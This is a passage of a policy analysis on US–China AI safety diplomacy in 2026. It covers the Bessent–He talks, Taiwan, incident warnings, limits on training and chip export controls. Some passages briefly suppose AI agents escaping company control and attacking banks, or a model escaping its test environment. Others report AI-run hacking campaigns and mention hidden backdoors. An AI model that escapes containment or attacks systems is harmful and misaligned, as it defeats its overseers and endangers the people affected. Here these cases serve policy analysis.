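The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This sounds much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions," and a rule limited to major actions would not cover many uses of AI in war.

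Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain "under human control," but does not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more in private than his officials wanted to publish. Bessent may also have presented a general remark as an agreement, as the White House perhaps did with "super intelligence" in September. Without a text from both governments, it is hard to know what either has promised.

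Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is compartmentalization within AI itself, in which the two countries cooperate on military control and compete over everything else.

It is less clear what happened to the November dialogue. In September Bessent said senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. No public report seems to confirm that it took place. Yonhap had read the American text as referring to the leaders' meeting, so Washington may consider the promise kept. If officials did postpone a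 separate session, the chip rule is one possible reason, but there is no direct evidence for it, and they may simply not have been ready.

### Taiwan

Trump said on his way home from Beijing in May that he and Xi had discussed American arms sales to Taiwan "in great detail," according to the news summary *Trump wraps up China visit after talks with Xi Jinping*. The White House fact sheet on the visit did not mention Taiwan (The Federal, *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*). By discussing the sales with Xi, Trump raised the possibility that he would trade them for something else. In September the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged him to make clear that he would base the sales on Taiwan's security needs and American law, and not use them as "bargaining leverage" with Beijing.

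If Trump did use them this way, it would be bargaining linkage, but the published results do not show what he asked for in return. It probably wasn't the AI dialogue, because Washington proposed the alert system and China accepted a channel without any announced American concession on Taiwan. He is more likely to have asked for something on trade, since he wanted China to buy more American farm goods and coal.

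In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. According to Xinhua, Trump replied that he did not support Taiwan's independence. Xi also raised AI at the meeting but, in the published account, did not connect it to Taiwan. However, his warning was about relations as a whole, and a setback could include China suspending the AI talks, as it did other talks in 2022 and 2024.

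| Dispute | Date in 2026 | Visible effect on the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation accusations | 8 September | None; officials met 12 days later |
| Tariff truce | Extended in September to 10 January 2027 | Shared a meeting with AI; no known condition |
| H200 licensing | Still limited in November | None |
| Remote access to chips | 16 November | Leaders discussed AI three days later; the planned dialogue is unconfirmed |
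| Taiwan arms sales | Discussed in May | None so far |

These results are encouraging, but the talks have not faced a severe test. Both leaders wanted good relations in 2026 and had four meetings planned, so each had a reason to tolerate disputes that might have ended the talks in a year of worse relations. The AI talks had also required little of either country.

### What it means that one official handles both

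Security officials and diplomats ran the AI talks in 2024. Bessent and He now run both the AI and trade talks, although Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* had recommended handling export controls separately from a dialogue on AI risk.

The arrangement gives AI the attention of two senior officials who meet regularly. China's Commerce Ministry called the New York trade talks the eighth round. The Geneva AI talks had no such schedule and ended after one session. Bessent can also speak for Trump on subjects that matter to He Lifeng, which may make Chinese officials take the AI talks more seriously.

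The AI talks also follow the trade calendar. The two sides discussed AI just before the Washington summit and planned to do so again around the Shenzhen summit. If a tariff dispute led Bessent and He to stop meeting, the AI dialogue could stop too, even if neither government wanted it to. This kind of spillover is the clearest risk in the current structure.

Having one negotiator also makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs. But Bessent has less authority than Kissinger had when he bargained over Berlin and missiles. The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, writes the chip rules, and Bessent had spoken of differences with Lutnick before playing them down after Shenzhen. Bessent cannot offer China better chips unless Trump overrules or persuades Lutnick, and he does not control arms sales to Taiwan. So this structure ties AI most closely to tariffs, investment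 and farm goods, and leaves chips and Taiwan to Trump and Xi.

### The Miami meeting

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen, they did not announce the $30 billion of tariff cuts, and AsiaOne reported that the cuts and the future of the truce would probably be left to the Miami meeting. Bessent said he was approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view." Any AI agreement there is likely to be between the two countries alone, because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

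The truce expires less than a month after the summit. If Trump and Xi do not extend it in Miami, Bessent and He may have to deal with returning tariffs while they are still working out what counts as an AI incident.

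## Which parts of AI safety cooperation could be kept separate?

A dispute over chips or Taiwan might end some parts of AI safety cooperation while others continue. For example, if tariffs return in January 2027, the United States and China could still warn each other about a dangerous AI incident. Agreeing to limit how they train AI models would be much harder, with or without a tariff dispute.

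Four questions help identify which measures could be kept separate: whether a measure reveals or restricts something the two countries are competing over, who would run it, who loses if it stops, and whether it would need a legislature's consent. All four answers favored keeping the 1972 naval agreement separate. It limited no forces, naval officers ran it, sailors on both sides were at risk without it, and it didn't need a Senate vote.

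*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research could speed up dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper concludes that rivals could more easily research verification or write shared protocols than build shared infrastructure or test models together. But political disputes can still disrupt cooperation that carries little technical risk, and talks that reveal little may also be easy to cancel, as China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 suggests.

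| Measure | Does it reveal or restrict what they compete over? | Who would run it? | Who loses if it stops? | Would Congress have to consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Little, unless a warning describes an unreleased model | Duty officers in both governments, relying on AI companies | Both, and quickly in an emergency | No |
| Human control over military decisions | Little for nuclear weapons, much more for drones | Each country's armed forces | Both, if the promise was affecting what they did | Not for a declaration; probably for binding limits on weapons |
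| Action against criminals and terrorists | Little on biological weapons, more on hacking and open models | Police, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | Both, and other countries | Not for sharing warnings; yes for new duties on companies |
| Exchange of testing methods | Little for general methods, a lot for sensitive questions and results | Government institutes and company researchers | Both, but slowly | No |
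| Limits on training | Restricts it directly | Regulators and AI companies | Whichever side keeps to the limits after the other stops | Almost certainly |
| Verification of computing power | Reveals how much each side has and how it uses it | Inspectors, data-centre operators and chipmakers | Both, because any limits would then depend on trust | Probably, for access to private data centres |

China's National People's Congress might also have to approve some of these measures, but Communist Party leaders control it, so the US Congress is more likely to block them.

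### Incidents and military decisions

A government can give a useful warning without explaining how its companies' models work. Suppose an American company lost control of AI agents that began attacking Chinese banks. Chinese officials would need to know which systems were at risk, how to recognise the attack and whether the company could stop it, but they would not need the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues thought protocols were easier to share if they specified outcomes instead of actions, and that a common definition of an AI incident would help the two countries' monitoring systems work together.

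Deciding what to report is harder when an incident stays inside a company. If Washington told Beijing that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, it would also reveal what that model could do. The two governments could avoid this by reporting only incidents that threaten systems outside the company, but then they would not share the near misses that might have taught them the most.

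A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons involves no regular meetings that either government could cancel in protest. Without meetings, though, neither has a routine way to check that the other is keeping the promise. The two governments might still share some technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to the obvious shared benefit and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without giving away weapons secrets. Methods for confirming that a person has approved a launch order might be similarly safe to share.

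A rule requiring human approval for all military decisions would be much harder to separate from the rivalry. The US and Chinese militaries are both preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, and officers would judge the rule by its effect on that war. Drones that wait for human approval might lose to drones that do not.

### Criminals, terrorists and testing methods

Stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI looks like the easiest shared goal. In May 2026 Bessent said he wanted a protocol to ensure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also says that both countries have a national security interest in preventing such groups from using AI for attacks.

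But Bessent's wording affects the two countries unequally. Chinese companies compete partly by releasing models that anyone can download, while most leading American models are closed. A strict rule against letting criminals obtain powerful models would therefore restrict China's strategy more than America's. A narrower agreement, perhaps to warn each other about a planned biological attack, would avoid this problem.

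Cooperation against hacking would be harder to keep separate because governments hack too. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, hackers linked to Beijing may have obtained nearly every American's phone data in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to impose sanctions over the campaign because officials feared damaging the trade deal. The month before, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had reported that hackers affiliated with China used AI to run a largely autonomous spying campaign. An American official who explained how to detect criminal hackers might also teach Chinese state hackers how to avoid detection.

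In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing worries that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. Her colleague Paul Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China benefit from such models for defence. That would do more for Chinese security than a warning line, but the same models can find weaknesses to attack as well as to repair.

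Some testing methods are also safer to share than others. Sharing general software for running tests carries little risk, and Bucknall and colleagues give Inspect, a British government platform, as an example. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon are riskier to share, because the questions and correct answers may be secret. Safety research can also make models more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers improved both their safety and their performance.

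Some Americans want these exchanges partly for what they would reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue would show Washington where China was going with AI and help it understand, and perhaps exploit, Chinese vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good argument for persuading American hardliners, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say very little.

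A Chinese condition could bring Congress into the exchange as well. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a late-August post by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, which said that before any "substantive" talks, Washington must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Only Congress could impose such rules on companies nationwide. The September talks went ahead anyway, so the condition may have been an opening position.

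### Limits on training

Anthropic has already adopted one kind of limit on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

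A foreign government could not confirm such a wait by counting chips, because the company could use the same chips for other work in the meantime. Someone inside the company would have to check. Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to every frontier company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). American and Chinese companies might accept evaluators from their own countries. But an evaluator who reported to the rival government would learn much of what each side most wants to hide.

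Governments could instead limit the computing power that a developer uses to train a model. Outsiders could check this more easily, but the limit would weaken with time. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match today's largest permitted model next year with a tenth of the computing power.

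The two sides would also have to agree on a level. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose the United States has 100 units and China has 10. If both accepted a ceiling of 10, the United States would lose nine-tenths of its capacity and China would lose nothing. If both cut by half, the United States would still have ten times as much as China. To settle on anything in between, they would have to decide how large a lead the United States could keep. American export controls are meant to preserve that lead, so negotiators could not keep the controls out of the talks.

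Congress would almost certainly have to give the government power to enforce such limits on private companies. It could approve the agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses instead of two-thirds of the Senate, as it did for SALT I's limits on offensive missiles in 1972. Even so, legislators could add conditions about Taiwan or human rights.

### Why chips are the hardest

Chips are hard to separate from safety because Washington both restricts their export to hold China back and uses them as a bargaining tool. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026), Trump let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20%. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington would relax the controls for money.

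Chips are also a likely means of checking an agreement. Engineers can copy data and algorithms, but large data centres are expensive and fairly visible. IFP describes several ways to verify what happens inside them:

- Meters could record power use and other signals to show what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure features in the chips could confirm claims about how they are used.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match.
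- A trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then erase its memory.

None of these methods is mature, and IFP says barely 50 people work on them worldwide. Without them, governments would probably have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

The two countries could keep joint research on verification methods fairly separate. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only sensors with an agreed resolution. Researchers could likewise design a meter that measured only one thing. Either side might try to hide a weakness in the meter, but the developers could publish the design and pay outsiders to look for flaws. American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, which helped negotiators make progress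 on arms control.

Using the methods would be harder to separate from export controls. An agreement would probably begin with each country declaring how many advanced chips it had and where they were. Some of the chips in China are there illegally under American law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire writes that senators repeatedly asked Huang, Nvidia's longtime leader, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them, and did not get a clear answer. If China declared the smuggled chips, it would help American investigators find the smugglers, but leaving them out would undermine the agreement from the start. Washington could promise not to use the information for enforcement, but that would mean changing how it applied export controls.

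American officials also want some of the same tools for enforcement. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification on AI chips to help detect smuggling. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department keep a chip registry, and points out that it would support both verification and intelligence collection. Chinese buyers already worry about tampering, because American rules from January 2026 send their chips through the United States for testing. They would have trouble believing that a tracking device was only for a safety agreement.

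The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance," the idea of governing AI through computing power. If that is right, the suspicion has some basis, because the arguments for counting chips and for denying them to China developed together.

Export controls may also make verification harder. According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese companies supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerator chips shipped in their home market in 2025. Secure features in American chips would not cover those chips. The harder Washington pushes China towards Chinese chips, the more an agreement would depend on Chinese manufacturers or on meters that work with any chip. But selling China more American chips would give it more computing power that an agreement would have to limit.

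### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Supporters of separate talks would leave chips aside and start small. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said Trump and Xi needed only to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also called for more dialogue. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposed sharing information about risks and ways of assessing them, without expecting an agreement yet. Separate talks could work for warnings and general testing methods, but they would not lead to limits on training unless the two sides later took up the issues they had set aside.

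Others want to use chips or the threat of restrictions as leverage. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get both sides to slow down. This is a form of linkage, and it can work only if Chinese leaders expect a deal to spare them American restrictions they would otherwise face.

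Trump may soon be unable to promise Xi Nvidia's Blackwell chips, just as Ford could not promise Brezhnev unconditional normal tariffs. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026, and the act would bar sales of those chips to China for at least 18 months. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a formula that might suit a future bargain. The United States would match the quality of the chips it exports to that of China's own and keep a fixed advantage, though Chinese leaders might still see this as permanent second place.

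Amodei wants both tight controls and cooperation with China. He argues that any global slowdown would need China's cooperation because its capabilities are advanced, but that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would also benefit commercially from the controls.

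The argument for controls is that a country with a large lead has time to be careful. IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months. If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, three waits would use up that lead. IFP thinks tighter controls and action against distillation might together extend the lead to more than two years. It also says a larger lead would give Washington leverage in negotiations, but none of its 23 recommendations offers China looser controls in return.

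Opponents such as Huang argue that controls speed up China's drive to supply itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
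| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement adds most to the American lead if Chinese production stays weak. If Huang is right that controls strengthen Chinese production, the lead would be something like 5 times with or without strict controls. Rhodium Group also identifies a deeper disagreement over whether AI that can build its successors without human help would give the leading country a decisive advantage. If it would, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, but if the benefits come gradually, restricting chips may not be worth the damage to cooperation.

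Many Chinese commentators doubt that Washington can seek safety while holding China back. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook." In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to someone in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks, and say China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of sales in place of fair market access.

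This objection is strongest against limits on training, because China would be accepting them while the United States worked to keep it behind. It is weaker against warnings, which would help protect Chinese banks and power stations whatever chips China could buy. The Fudan researchers themselves say that China appears willing to discuss AI safety, and Chinese officials have opened talks and accepted an incident channel while the controls remain in force.
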